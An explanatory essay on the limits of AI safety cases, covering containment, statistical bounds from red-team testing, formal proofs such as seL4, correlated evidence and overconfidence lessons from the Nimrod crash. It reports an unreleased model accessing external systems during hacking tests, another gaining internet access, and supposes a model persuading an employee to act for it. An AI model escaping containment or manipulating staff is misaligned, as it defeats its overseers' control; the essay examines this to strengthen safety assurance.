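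An argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm stops working when the model becomes more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) shows how soon that can happen. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

New evidence can also undermine safety arguments based on control. eWeek reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking abilities. In response, the company tightened its containment and paused its largest planned training run of that kind. It paused work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Any safety case that assumed the old containment was secure would have needed revision.

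Aviation and AI laboratories also differ in who judges the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an outside authority. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) published a further framework in May that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

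These safety cases also have statistical limits. If 300 independent attempts to make a model misbehave all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. Like other bounds from sampling, this one does not cover a user who keeps trying. A sound verifier cannot yet improve on this bound, because it raises an alarm in every case and so supports no claim.

Proofs could be useful sooner for the ordinary software that surrounds a model. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. A kernel controls what each program on a computer may access, so a laboratory could use such a proof to support one claim about containment. Even a correct kernel would not stop a model from persuading an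 employee to act on its behalf.

### How much weight a partial proof can bear

A safety case does not need any one piece of evidence to be complete. Tests miss rare inputs, and containment can fail, so a proof that covers part of the system may still be worth including. If the proofs and the tests each have a 10% chance of misleading the engineer, and their errors are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%.

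Separate pieces of evidence often share an assumption, however. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the recorded images do not resemble future ones, in which case both the proofs and the tests mislead. Each then needs only a further 5.3% chance of error from other causes to reach 10% in total. The chance that both mislead is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

about five times as high as before. A partial proof therefore adds most when it depends on different assumptions from the other evidence. A proof about every input to a small controller, for example, does not depend on how anyone chose the test data.

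Partial proofs can also make readers too confident. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. A mathematical proof is especially persuasive, and a reader who hears that a network is "formally verified" may not ask which property the verifier checked, or on how many inputs.

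This kind of overconfidence has contributed to deaths in aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. When the contractor handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the customer accepted the case. Although no neural network or formal proof was involved, the open hazards were much like a verifier's unresolved cases, since nobody had shown that they were safe.

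Writers can reduce this danger by including the unresolved cases in the claim itself. For the certified photograph classifier that De Palma trained for changes of up to 2/255, a company could write that out of every 1,000 test photographs, the verifier proved about 646 correct and stable, the network failed on about 293, and about 61 remain undecided. A regulator could then work out that the network's failure rate on such photographs is between about 29% and 35%, which would not be possible if the company wrote only "robust to small changes, with formal proof".
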